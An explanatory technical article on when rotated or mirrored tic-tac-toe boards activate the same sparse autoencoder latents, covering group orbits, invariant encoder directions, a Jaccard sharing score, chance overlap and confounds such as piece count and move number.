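# When symmetric inputs activate the same sparse autoencoder latents: symmetry classes, relative frames and confounds

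## What are sparse autoencoder latents, symmetries and orbits?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a weighted sum of a few components chosen from thousands. Each unit that can contribute a component is called a latent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, treat latents as candidates for the concepts the larger network uses. They usually interpret a latent by looking for what the inputs that activate it have in common.

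Symmetry complicates that method. Suppose a network takes tic-tac-toe positions as input. A board with a single X in the top left corner activates five latents most strongly, and a quarter turn of the board, which puts the X in the top right corner, activates the same five. The two boards share no occupied square. The latents may represent a mark in any corner, or only that one mark is on the board and O moves next. To tell such readings apart, we need to know how a latent gets its value and which boards count as rotated or mirrored copies of one another.

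### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a vector of numbers called activations. Most current language models are transformers, which keep one running vector for each token (a word, part of a word or, in a game transcript, a move). Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. It has the same number of entries at every layer, which makes it a convenient place to examine what the network has computed so far.

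Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of two such models, one for chess and one for Othello. Both models had learned from lists of moves alone, without the board as input. Each autoencoder took as input the 512 numbers in its model's residual stream after the sixth of eight layers.

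Write $x$ for an activation vector of $n$ numbers, and let the autoencoder have $m$ latents, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. In the standard design the encoder computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big).$$

Row $i$ of the matrix $W_e$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$. The encoder subtracts a fixed vector $b_d$ from $x$, measures how far the result points along the encoder direction, and adds a bias. The function ReLU then replaces negative values with zero. What remains, $f_i(x)$, is the activation of latent $i$. The decoder rebuilds the vector from these activations:

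$$\hat{x} = f_1(x)\,d_1 + f_2(x)\,d_2 + \dots + f_m(x)\,d_m + b_d.$$

Here $d_i$ is the unit-length decoder direction of latent $i$, and the dictionary is the full set of these decoder directions. The direction that sets a latent's activation can differ from $d_i$, the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction.

Training adjusts all these weights to make a loss small, on average over many activation vectors:

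$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up for sparsity. The decoder directions have a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking every activation and lengthening the directions to compensate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the penalty also pulls the nonzero activations below the values that would reconstruct $x$ best.

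A TopK sparse autoencoder achieves sparsity by limiting how many latents can be nonzero at once. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) describes the steps for an autoencoder on a vision model: compute each latent's pre-ReLU value, apply the ReLU, keep the $k$ largest results, set the others to zero, and decode. With four latents, $k = 2$ and initial values of 2.1, −0.4, 0.9 and 1.6, the ReLU sets the −0.4 to zero and the limit then sets the 0.9 to zero. The reconstruction is $2.1\,d_1 + 1.6\,d_4$ plus the fixed vector.

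The top latents of an input are the $k$ latents with the largest activations on it. In a TopK autoencoder, these are all the latents that are active. In an autoencoder trained with a sparsity penalty, the number of active latents varies between inputs, so the researcher has to choose how many to compare.

### Latents as candidate variables

Researchers commonly interpret latents as features that the model uses in its computation, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. The loss does not require this, because neither of its terms depends on what the network's later layers do with the activation vector. A latent is therefore a candidate variable. It may match a quantity that the network computes with, or it may just be useful for reconstructing activation vectors.

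A short calculation in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows how loose the connection can be. Take a linear autoencoder, without ReLU or penalty, that decodes with a matrix $W$ of perpendicular unit columns and encodes with its transpose. Now replace $W$ by $W' = WQ$, where $Q$ is any rotation of the latent coordinates. Because $QQ^\top$ is the identity,

$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top,$$

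so the two autoencoders reconstruct every input identically. Their latents differ all the same, since the old values $z$ have become $Q^\top z$. If $Q$ turns two coordinates by 45 degrees, a signal that had the value 1 in a single latent now appears in two latents, with a size of about 0.71 in each.

A sparsity penalty would favour the first arrangement, whose activation sizes sum to 1, compared with 1.41 for the second. This is why sparse training is expected to find meaningful directions, but tests on artificial data, where the true directions are known, give mixed support. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) built activation vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions and trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents on them. Three variants (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. The TopK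 variant recovered nearly all of them when every direction was active equally often, which is an easier condition than in real networks.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) used data in which some features systematically occur together. In 200 training runs, reconstruction was almost perfect, but no run recovered the whole dictionary. The learned directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with the true ones, where 1 means the same direction, which was below the test's threshold of 0.95.

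Real networks have no list of true directions to check latents against, but other results suggest caution. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) states its finding in its title. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that individual tokens or short stretches of context explained the vast majority of the latents that had looked like signs of reasoning. Results from the board game models are more encouraging. Karvonen and colleagues found one latent that detects a knight on f3 belonging to the player to move, and another that detects moves that answer a check by creating a pin, anywhere on the board. They also report many latents that track only surface properties of the input, such as the presence of certain tokens.

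### Groups acting on a board

The terms for rotated and reflected boards come from group theory. A group is a set of operations with a rule for combining any two of them into a single operation in the set. The rule must be associative, one operation (the identity) must change nothing, and every operation must have an inverse that undoes it. The four rotations of a square, by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, form the group C4. Adding the reflections across the vertical axis, the horizontal axis and the two diagonals gives the group D4, which has eight members.

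The order of operations matters in D4. A left-right reflection followed by a clockwise quarter turn moves an X from the top left corner to the bottom right. Applying the same two operations in the opposite order returns it to the top left.

A group acts on a set when each operation $g$ in the group turns each member $x$ of the set into a member $gx$. The identity must leave every $x$ unchanged, and applying $h$ and then $g$ must give the same result as applying their combination $gh$. Here the set consists of tic-tac-toe boards, and a geometric operation moves each X and O to its new square. The operations don't have to be geometric, so a group can also include swapping the two players' marks.

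The orbit of a board, or its symmetry class, is the set of all boards that the group can turn it into. The stabiliser of a board is the set of operations that leave it unchanged. The nine boards that hold a single X show how the two fit together. Under D4 they fall into three orbits:

| Square of the X | Boards in the orbit | Stabiliser of each board | Orbit size × stabiliser size |
|---|---|---|---|
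| Corner | 4 | 2 operations: the identity and the reflection in the diagonal through that corner | 8 |
| Edge | 4 | 2 operations: the identity and the reflection in the axis through that edge square | 8 |
| Centre | 1 | All 8 operations | 8 |

The size of a board's orbit times the size of its stabiliser is always 8. Applying the eight operations to a board gives eight results, some of which may be identical. Two operations $g$ and $h$ give the same result exactly when $g$ followed by the inverse of $h$ leaves the board unchanged, which means that this combination is in the stabiliser. Each distinct board therefore appears among the eight results as many times as the stabiliser has members.

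Which boards count as symmetric depends on the choice of group. For a single mark, C4 gives the same three orbits as D4, though with smaller stabilisers (of 1, 1 and 4 operations). But when a board has an X in the top left corner and an O on the square to its right, no rotation turns it into its mirror image, so the eight boards that form one orbit under D4 split into two orbits of four under C4.

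A function $f$ of a board $x$ is invariant if $f(gx) = f(x)$ for every operation $g$ in the group, and equivariant if $f(gx) = g f(x)$. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) uses this notation. The number of Xs on the board and the player to move are both invariant under D4. The set of best moves is equivariant. For example, if the only best move is the top left corner, then after a clockwise quarter turn it is the top right corner.

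Some functions are neither invariant nor equivariant. One example is the row of a single mark, because the row after a quarter turn depends on the old column and can't be worked out from the old row alone. The row and column together are equivariant.

### The boards of the full game

Tic-tac-toe is small enough that every board can be counted. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) enumerates them to study what small language models represent when they learn to play the game. There are 19,683 ways to fill nine squares with X, O or nothing, and legal play from the empty board reaches 5,478 of them, including 958 where the game is over. Under D4, these 5,478 boards form 765 orbits.

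Orbit sizes must divide 8, so an orbit can have one, two, four or eight boards. Of the 765 orbits, 612 have eight boards, 141 have four, 6 have two and 6 have one, for a total of 4,896 + 564 + 12 + 6 = 5,478 boards. Most boards are in orbits of eight, which means they have no symmetry of their own. Six boards are unchanged by every operation, including the empty board and the board with a single X in the centre.

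A program can check whether two boards belong to the same orbit by comparing their canonical forms, where a canonical form is one standard representative for each orbit. Nagar and Tan generate the eight rotated and reflected versions of a board, write each as a string of symbols row by row, and keep the smallest string. With 0 for an empty square, 1 for X and 2 for O, a board with a single X in the top left corner is written as 100000000. The smallest of its eight strings is 000000001, and boards with a single X in any other corner have the same canonical form. A single X on any edge square gives 000000010, and a single X in the centre gives 000010000.

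The canonical form is an invariant function that takes a different value on each orbit. The number of marks is also invariant, but it is 1 for the corner, edge and centre boards, which belong to different orbits. Nagar and Tan used the canonical form to assign whole orbits to the training set or the test set, so that no test board had a turned or mirrored copy among the training boards.

### Measuring shared latents and testing their role

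The sharing score turns "the same top latents" into a number. Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of top latents of two inputs. The score is the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union, a ratio that statisticians call the Jaccard similarity:

$$S(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose the top five latents on a board are 12, 40, 77, 301 and 950, and those on the same board after a quarter turn are 12, 40, 77, 518 and 903. Three latents appear in both sets and seven appear in at least one, so the score is 3/7, or about 0.43. The score is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no latents. When the sets partly overlap, the score is lower than the fraction of each set that is shared. Two inputs that share four of their top five latents score 4/6, or about 0.67, rather than 0.8.

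Earlier papers use the ratio in similar ways. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) applies it to sets of active latents. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) applies it to hidden neurons. It averages the ratio over 8,192 pairs of samples from the same group (a grouping of the data, with no symmetry implied) and over 8,192 pairs from different groups, then takes the difference. A comparison like this is necessary because even two random sets of $k$ latents out of $m$ share $k^2/m$ latents on average, as *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes.

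If an operation belongs to a board's stabiliser, it leaves the board unchanged and the score is 1 whatever the network has learned, so such pairs have to be left out. The score also ignores how strongly the latents activate. A board and its quarter turn can share all five top latents but activate them to different degrees, and those differences may encode the pose, which is the input's position within its orbit.

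Three other methods help establish what activations contain and what they do. A linear probe is a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, trained to predict a property of the input from the activation vector. If the probe predicts accurately on new inputs, the activations contain that information in an easily accessible form, though the network may not use it.

Ablation removes part of the computation, for instance by setting one latent to zero before decoding, and measures how the network's output changes. Activation patching replaces some of the activations on one input, the receiver, with the corresponding activations from another, the donor. If the output changes to the answer appropriate to the donor, the replaced activations carried information the network's answer depends on.

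## What could a latent shared by symmetric inputs encode?

A latent active on both a board and its quarter turn may identify their orbit, or it may encode something less specific, such as the number of marks in corners. The network may also have re-encoded the two boards so that their representations are similar by that layer, or the latent may track a property unrelated to rotation. These explanations imply different results for other pairs of boards.

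### What each reading implies

On the most specific reading, the shared latents identify the orbit and the network stores the pose somewhere else. Marchetti, Tegnér and colleagues (2022) prove in *Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition* that data always divide into orbit and pose when the group acts freely, meaning that every operation except the identity changes every input. Each input then corresponds to exactly one pair $(O, g)$, where $O$ is its orbit and the pose $g$ is the operation that produces it from a chosen reference member of that orbit. Applying a further operation $k$ turns $(O, g)$ into $(O, kg)$, which changes only the pose.

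D4 does not act freely on every tic-tac-toe board. The theorem applies to the 612 orbits of eight boards, but a board with one X in a corner has only four poses, because one of the reflections leaves it unchanged. The pose also depends on which board in the orbit is chosen as the reference, and the symmetry does not determine that choice. Marchetti and colleagues show that two equivariant codes for the same data can differ by a separate change of reference in each orbit. A network could therefore encode every pose without any latent that means "turned by 90 degrees" for all boards.

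The pose could be encoded in several places. In *Unsupervised Learning of Group Invariant and Equivariant Representations*, Winter, Bertolini and colleagues (2022) designed an autoencoder to represent it separately. One part of the code is invariant, and the network also learns to predict the group operation that aligns the output with the input. An ordinary sparse autoencoder isn't divided this way, but it could encode the pose in how strongly the shared latents activate, or in weaker latents outside the top $k$. If every latent had exactly the same activation on two boards, the decoder would give both the same reconstruction, and any difference between their original vectors would be in the reconstruction error. The pose could also be in another layer or in another token's vector.

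A latent can be invariant without identifying the orbit. For example, the number of marks in the corners stays the same when the board is rotated, but many orbits have the same number. If a latent encodes a property like this, boards from different orbits will share the latent whenever they have the same value of that property.

Symmetric inputs can also share a latent because the network describes them in a relative frame, which gives them the same description before they reach the autoencoder. *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (2021) uses frames computed from the input. For lists of numbers, where the symmetry is adding the same amount to every entry, the frame can be the mean. Subtracting the mean turns both (3, 5, 10) and (103, 105, 110) into (−3, −1, 4). In a board game, describing pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of by colour gives the same description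 to positions that differ only in which colour is which. For rotations, a network could turn every board to a standard orientation, such as the canonical form that Nagar and Tan compute.

Once such a recoding is complete, the two inputs have nearly the same activation vector. They should then share almost all their latents, with almost equal activations, including latents for small details such as one piece on one square. In earlier layers, their activation vectors should still differ. A latent that identifies an orbit would be specific to whole positions, whereas latents in a relative frame can each describe a small part of the position.

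Finally, the latent may track a confound. A board and its quarter turn have the same number of marks, the same player to move and the same move number. Each of these is also an invariant coarser than the orbit, but its invariance does not depend on the geometry of the board. Moving the marks to arbitrary squares keeps their number the same but usually changes how many are in corners. Nagar and Tan compared pairs of boards from the same orbit with unrelated pairs from the same stage of the game. A language model's activations were more similar for the same-orbit pair about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Nagar and Tan attribute part of this difference to shared piece counts and line patterns.

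A dictionary could instead have a separate latent for each orientation. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) describes earlier findings of this pattern in an image-recognition network, where several neurons detect curves at different angles and activity passes from one to the next as the image turns. With such latents, a board and its quarter turn may have a sharing score of 0, even though the top latents of one board and the rotation together determine those of the other.

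The size of such a family depends on the symmetry of the pattern it detects. Gorton found that a line feature matched itself after a half turn, while curve features matched themselves only after a full turn. Lines therefore need half as many latents as curves at the same angular spacing.

| Reading | Top latents on a board and its turned copy | Top latents on boards from different orbits with equal piece counts | Where the pose is |
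|---|---|---|---|
| The latents identify the orbit | Same | Different | In activation strengths, weaker latents, the reconstruction error, or another layer or token |
| The latents measure a coarser invariant | Same | Same if the boards agree on the property | The shared latents give no indication |
| The network uses a relative frame | Same, with almost equal activations | Different where the relative descriptions differ | In whatever records the frame, such as the player to move |
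| The latents track piece counts | Same | Same | The shared latents give no indication |
| Each orientation has its own latents | Different, in a way the operation determines | Different | In which latents are active |

### The condition for an invariant latent

Write $h(x)$ for the activation vector that the network produces on input $x$. Suppose that each operation $g$ acts on activations through a matrix $R(g)$ that is the same for all inputs:

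$$h(gx) = R(g)\,h(x).$$

This is an assumption about the network. Erdogan and Lucic adopt it as an approximation, and their measurements on several image models support it.

A latent with encoder direction $w$ and bias $b$ has the pre-activation $a(x) = w \cdot (h(x) - b_d) + b$, which is its value before ReLU or TopK. When the input changes from $x$ to $gx$, the bias terms cancel and the pre-activation changes by

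$$a(gx) - a(x) = w \cdot R(g)h(x) - w \cdot h(x) = \big(R(g)^\top w - w\big) \cdot h(x).$$

This is zero for every input exactly when the vector in brackets is perpendicular to every activation vector. If the activation vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. The latent then has the same pre-activation throughout every orbit if and only if

$$R(g)^\top w = w \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the group.}$$

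The same equation appears in the design of networks with built-in symmetry. In *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020) look for weight matrices $W$ that satisfy

$$K(g)\,W = W\,R(g),$$

where $K(g)$ describes how the layer's outputs should change when the input undergoes $g$. Let the rows of $W$ be the encoder directions of the latents. If $K(g)$ is the identity, the outputs do not change, and the equation reduces to the condition above. If $K(g)$ is a permutation matrix, the operation reorders the outputs, as it does when each orientation has its own latent. For the value of latent $i$ on $x$ to reappear as the value of latent $j$ on $gx$, the directions must satisfy $w_i = R(g)^\top w_j$, and the two latents need matching biases.

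### Finding and counting the invariant directions

Averaging over the group finds all the directions that meet the condition. The construction is simplest when the matrices $R(g)$ preserve lengths, as they do when an operation only moves entries of the vector to new places. The transpose of $R(g)$ is then the matrix of the inverse operation. Since the group contains every inverse, the condition on $w$ just requires every $R(g)$ to leave $w$ unchanged. For finite groups of this kind, *A Classification of G-invariant Shallow Neural Networks* (2022) gives the projection onto the unchanged vectors as

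$$P = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} R(g),$$

where $|G|$ is the number of operations.

This works for two reasons. First, $Pv$ is invariant for any vector $v$. Applying an operation $k$ from the group to $Pv$ replaces each $R(g)$ in the sum with $R(kg)$. As $g$ runs through the group, $kg$ runs through the same elements in a different order, so the sum doesn't change. Second, if $v$ is already invariant, every term in the average equals $v$, so $Pv = v$.

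The number of independent invariant directions follows from the trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and also of its eigenvalues. A projection has eigenvalue 1 for each dimension of the space it projects onto and 0 for the rest, so its trace equals the dimension of that space. The trace of an average is the average of the traces, which gives

$$\text{number of invariant directions} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \operatorname{trace} R(g).$$

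*Invariant and Equivariant Graph Networks* (2018) uses this formula to count the invariant linear layers available to a graph network. If the matrices $R(g)$ do not preserve lengths, the average of their transposes projects onto the permitted encoder directions instead. The dimension is the same, because a matrix and its transpose have the same trace.

### When the condition and the sharing score disagree

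Activation vectors do not always span the space. When they don't, the change in $w$ only has to be perpendicular to the activation vectors that occur. For example, suppose a layer has three entries for each square, one each for X, O and empty, exactly one of which is 1 and the others 0. An encoder direction with weight 1 on all three entries for the top left square and 0 everywhere else fails the invariance condition, because a quarter turn moves those weights to another corner. The latent still has the value 1 on every board, because the top left square is always X, O or empty.

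ReLU can hide a difference between symmetric inputs. If a latent's pre-activation is −0.2 on a board and −3.1 on the same board rotated by 90 degrees, ReLU sets both values to 0, so the latent is inactive on both boards even though its pre-activation is far from invariant.

TopK can make the sharing score disagree with the condition in either direction. In the earlier example, four latents have values of 2.1, −0.4, 0.9 and 1.6, and $k = 2$ keeps the first and the fourth. If the values on the turned board are 1.3, −0.8, 0.2 and 2.6, the top latents are again the first and the fourth, so the sharing score is 1 even though all four values have changed. If the values are instead 2.1, 1.9, 0.9 and 1.6, the second latent displaces the fourth, even though the fourth has the same pre-activation on both boards.

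A high sharing score therefore does not prove that the latents are invariant, and some latents may be invariant even when the score is lower. Comparing the pre-activations is a more direct check.

### The linear invariants of a tic-tac-toe board

Describe one player's marks by nine numbers, with 1 for a square that has a mark and 0 for any other square. Each operation in D4 moves these numbers around, so $R(g)$ is a permutation matrix, and its trace is the number of squares that stay in place. The identity keeps all nine in place. The three other rotations keep only the centre. Each of the four reflections keeps the three squares on its axis. The average trace is

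$$\frac{9 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3}{8} = 3.$$

The three dimensions correspond to the three kinds of square. An invariant encoder direction must give all corners the same weight $\alpha$ and all edge squares the same weight $\beta$, while the centre can have its own weight $\gamma$. Up to a constant, the latent's pre-activation is

$$\alpha \times (\text{marks in corners}) + \beta \times (\text{marks on edges}) + \gamma \times (\text{mark in the centre}).$$

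For example, the projection $P$ turns a direction that reads only the top left corner, with weight 1, into one that reads all four corners, with weight 1/4 each.

If $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, the latent counts all the player's marks. This count stays the same under any rearrangement of the nine squares, so one of the three dimensions is a pure confound. The other two depend on the distinction between corners, edges and centre, but they still only reflect how many marks the player has in each of these groups.

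Counts do not determine a board's orbit. Suppose one board has X in the top left and top right corners, and another has X in the top left and bottom right. No rotation or reflection turns the first into the second, because adjacent corners stay adjacent. But both boards have two marks in corners and none elsewhere, so every invariant linear latent has the same pre-activation on both, and therefore the same activation after ReLU.

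This happens often. The 36 ways to place two marks form eight orbits but give only five combinations of corner, edge and centre counts. With any number of marks, the 512 possible placements form 102 orbits, which linear invariants sort into only 50 groups, because the corner and edge counts each range from 0 to 4 and the centre count is 0 or 1 (5 × 5 × 2 = 50).

### Invariance and separation between orbits

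*On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning* (Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio, 2015) pairs invariance with selectivity, which requires that two inputs have the same representation only if they belong to the same orbit. A representation that meets both requirements identifies each input's orbit. A constant function is invariant, but it is not selective unless there is only one orbit.

A latent that is active on every board would likewise raise the sharing score of every symmetric pair, so high sharing within orbits is evidence of a code for the orbit only if sharing between different orbits is low. Training a network for invariance has the same problem, because a network that maps all inputs to one point is invariant. Marchetti and colleagues add a loss term that spreads the codes for different inputs apart.

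Distinguishing the two-corner boards requires a nonlinear step before averaging. Anselmi and colleagues compare the input with every transformed copy of a template, apply a nonlinear function to each result, and average. If the template is two marks in adjacent corners, it has four distinct copies under D4. A board with X in two adjacent corners overlaps these copies in 2, 1, 1 and 0 squares, while a board with X in opposite corners overlaps each copy in 1 square. Without the nonlinear step, both averages are 1, because a linear invariant can't distinguish these boards.

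If we subtract 1 from each overlap and apply ReLU before averaging, the first board gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 1/4, and the second gives 0 throughout. This nonlinear average is still invariant, but it separates the orbits. A network could compute it with four hidden neurons, one for each pair of adjacent corners, and a later layer that adds them up. If that sum is already part of $h(x)$, a single linear latent can recover it. So the limit of three invariant directions applies to an autoencoder trained on the raw nine numbers, but a network's hidden layer may have many more.

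Anselmi and colleagues prove that averages of this kind can identify every orbit, given all possible templates and a step function at every threshold. Their proof assumes that the group's operations can be combined in any order, which isn't true of D4. The key step still holds for any finite group, because two different orbits have no members in common, so the sets of results they produce cannot match for every template. With a limited number of templates, the averages remain invariant but may not separate some orbits. The number of templates needed to keep the error in the distances between inputs small grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs.

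Polynomials give another way to measure how much nonlinearity is necessary. Number the squares from 1 to 9, row by row, and write $x_i$ for the entry of square $i$. The invariant

$$x_1x_3 + x_3x_9 + x_9x_7 + x_7x_1$$

is 1 for two adjacent corners and 0 for two opposite ones. *Invariant Kernels* (2025) extends the average-trace formula to polynomials, by counting how many products of variables each operation leaves in place. The identity keeps all 36 products of two different squares. A quarter turn in either direction keeps none, a half turn keeps four and each reflection keeps six, so the average is (36 + 0 + 0 + 4 + 24)/8 = 8. There is one independent invariant for each of the eight orbits of boards with two marks.

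*Degree Bounds for Separating Polynomial and Neural Invariants for Point Clouds* (2026) defines the separating degree as the smallest degree at which polynomial invariants distinguish every pair of orbits that polynomial invariants of any degree can distinguish. For a finite group, polynomial invariants can distinguish all orbits, and the separating degree is at most the number of operations in the group, according to a theorem in *Invariant Theory* (2024). D4 has eight operations, so the separating degree for one player's marks is at most 8, and the two-corner boards show that it is more than 1.

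*Towards a bilipschitz invariant theory* (2023) explains that any invariant classifier is an invariant feature map followed by an ordinary classifier, and that the feature map is most expressive if it separates every pair of orbits. But a classifier that only has to report how many marks are on the board can use a much coarser map.

A single latent doesn't have to identify an orbit either. One latent might detect marks in adjacent corners, another a mark in the centre, and a third an open line. Each would be active on boards from many orbits, but the combination could occur in only one. Ten yes-or-no properties have 1,024 combinations, enough in principle to label all 765 orbits of legal boards. Researchers testing whether latents identify orbits therefore have to compare the whole set of top latents, using matched pairs from different orbits.

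The two-corner boards work as a matched pair if each also has an O in the centre. Both are then legal positions with O to move, and all their counts are the same. With X in adjacent corners, O must take the edge square between them or lose on X's next move. With X in opposite corners, O has no immediate threat to block but must still take an edge square, because a corner loses against correct play. A network that encoded only the counts could not select correct moves on both boards.

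### Why choosing a move requires the pose

Rotating the board also rotates the best move. If X is in the top left and top right corners and O is in the centre, O must play the top edge square. After a clockwise quarter turn, O must play the right edge square.

Van der Pol and colleagues express this for decision problems in general. When the rules and rewards are symmetric, the value of a position under optimal play is invariant. A policy that respects the symmetry is equivariant:

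$$\pi(gx) = K(g)\,\pi(x),$$

where $\pi(x)$ lists the probability of each move and $K(g)$ moves each probability to the corresponding move on the transformed board. A network that only predicts whether a position is won, drawn or lost could discard the pose completely. A network that returns a move cannot.

If the output layers received exactly the same information for a board and its quarter turn, the network would choose the same move on both, and in the example above that move would be wrong on at least one of them. Two boards can still have identical top latents at one layer, as long as the pose reaches the output by another route. In a transformer, later layers can also use the vectors of other tokens, including those describing the board. In the model Nagar and Tan examined, the vector at the answer position determined the move only in late layers.

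A relative frame creates a similar need. In Nagar and Tan's data, the numbers 1 to 9 stand for X's moves and 10 to 18 for O's. A network that represents the board as "mine" and "yours" must also record whether X or O is moving to output the right number.

When a board is itself symmetric, an equivariant policy may be unable to pick a single best move. For example, after X opens in the centre, O's best replies are the four corners. A quarter turn leaves this board unchanged but moves each corner to another, so a policy that always picks the same corner can't be equivariant. Giving each corner a probability of 1/4 makes the policy equivariant here, which is one reason to define it as a list of probabilities.

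Nagar and Tan measured how often their best model chose corresponding moves on pairs of symmetric boards. It did so for 56.7 per cent of 1,484 pairs from orbits used in training and 57.7 per cent of 653 pairs from orbits it had never seen. Among pairs in which each board has exactly one best move, where an equivariant policy would score 100 per cent, the rates were 60.0 and 62.7 per cent.

They conclude that the policy does not use symmetry. The scores rule out a fully equivariant policy, but they do not show how the mismatches arise. The model also missed the best move on more than a quarter of boards, and errors that vary with orientation would lower the score too. A network that identified the orbit but lost the pose would tend to output the same square in every orientation, while a network that treated symmetric boards as unrelated would make mistakes without that pattern.

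## How much overlap arises without any code for the symmetry?

A board and the same board rotated 90 degrees can share top latents even when the network represents them as unrelated positions. Some of the overlap is chance, and some comes from properties the two boards share, such as the number of marks. Researchers need to know how high a sharing score would be without any code for the symmetry before they can use it as evidence about symmetry.

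### Chance overlap

Suppose the top latents of two inputs were random sets of $k$ latents out of $m$. Each latent would be in the first set with probability $k/m$ and in the second with the same probability, so it would be in both with probability $(k/m)^2$. Adding this up over all $m$ latents gives the chance overlap mentioned earlier:

$$m \times \left(\frac{k}{m}\right)^2 = \frac{k^2}{m}.$$

For $k = 32$ and $m = 8{,}192$, the expected overlap is 0.125 latents, so roughly one in eight pairs shares a latent. The sharing score is about 0.002.

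Latents in real dictionaries overlap much more, because some are active far more often than others. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines a latent as dense if it is active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. The researchers removed the directions of the dense latents from a language model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It had far fewer dense latents than an autoencoder trained after the directions of the same number of non-dense latents were removed. The density therefore comes from the language model's activations, and retraining the autoencoder will not remove it.

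If eight latents are in the top 32 on every input, the other 24 places go to the remaining 8,184 latents. The expected overlap is then $8 + 24^2/8{,}184 \approx 8.07$, and the sharing score is about $8.07/(64 - 8.07) \approx 0.14$. The eight latents raise the score about seventyfold, even though they carry no information about the board.

The general formula uses the frequency $p_i$, the fraction of inputs on which latent $i$ is among the top $k$. Two independently drawn inputs share

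$$\sum_i p_i^2 = \frac{k^2}{m} + m \operatorname{Var}(p)$$

latents on average, where $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ is the variance of the frequencies across the dictionary. The formula $k^2/m$ is therefore the lowest possible value, and it holds only if all latents are equally common. Researchers can estimate the frequencies from a sample of inputs and calculate the actual chance level.

### Correcting for frequency and activation size

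One correction excludes every latent above a chosen frequency. A more gradual correction gives latent $i$ the weight $\log(1/p_i)$ and divides the total weight of the shared latents by the total weight of all latents in either set. A latent that is always in the top $k$ then has weight 0, one there half the time has 0.69, and one there once in a thousand inputs has 6.9. The rarest latents have the largest weights and the least reliable frequency estimates, so the weights need an upper limit.

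Ranking latents by raw activation can mislead because latents have different ranges. Suppose one latent has the value 6 on a board and a maximum of 40 over the whole dataset, while another has the value 3 and a maximum of 4. The first ranks higher, although it is at 15 per cent of its maximum and the second is at 75 per cent. Karvonen and colleagues counted a latent as on only when its activation exceeded a set fraction of its own maximum. Activations can likewise be divided by each latent's maximum before ranking, though a high percentile is safer than the maximum, which can depend on one unusual input.

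A variant of the sharing score also takes account of how strongly the latents activate. With activations $a_i$ and $b_i$ on the two inputs, it is

$$\frac{\sum_i \min(a_i, b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i, b_i)}.$$

If the same latents are active on both boards but half as strongly on one, this score is 0.5, while the ordinary sharing score is 1.

### Properties that symmetric boards have in common

These corrections remove the overlap that any two inputs would have. Symmetric boards also share many properties that depend only loosely, or not at all, on their geometry.

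| Property | Why symmetric boards agree on it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Piece count | Rotations and reflections move pieces without adding or removing any | Use control boards with the same count for each player |
| Move number | A transformed game has the same number of moves | Compare boards at the same move |
| Token position | The two prompts or transcripts have the same length | Read activations at the same position |
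| Shared tokens | Prompts use the same words to describe any board, and a reflection leaves moves on its axis unchanged | Match the number of shared tokens, and repeat the test in another format |
| Legal-move count | Every legal move has a counterpart on the transformed board | Match the count |
| Game value | Optimal play leads to the same result | Match wins, draws and losses |
| Correct answer | The best move may be on a square that the operation leaves in place | Match whether the two answers coincide |

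In tic-tac-toe, controlling for the number of marks also controls for the move number, the player to move and, until the game ends, the number of legal moves. In Othello, positions at the same move number can have very different numbers of legal moves, so move number and number of legal moves need separate controls.

Move number can have a large effect. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) describe it as the strongest nuisance variable in their data from OthelloGPT, the Othello model that Karvonen and colleagues also used. They compared versions of a game that differed in a single move. That move was number 20 in 1,665 of the 2,415 games available for scoring, so they balanced the sample by selecting 20 games for each of 25 move numbers.

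The overlap due to such a property has a simple formula. Let $p_i(c)$ be the frequency of latent $i$ among inputs for which the property has the value $c$. Two inputs with the same value of $c$, but otherwise unrelated, share $\sum_i p_i(c)^2$ latents on average. Averaged over all values of $c$, this exceeds the overlap of two randomly chosen inputs by

$$\sum_i \operatorname{Var}_c\big[p_i(c)\big].$$

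For example, suppose a game has three equally common stages, and each stage has 12 latents that are always in the top 32 during that stage and never in the other stages. Two boards from the same stage share these 12 latents, while two random boards share 4 such latents on average. The 12 latents alone give a sharing score of 12/52, or about 0.23, without any information about where the pieces are.

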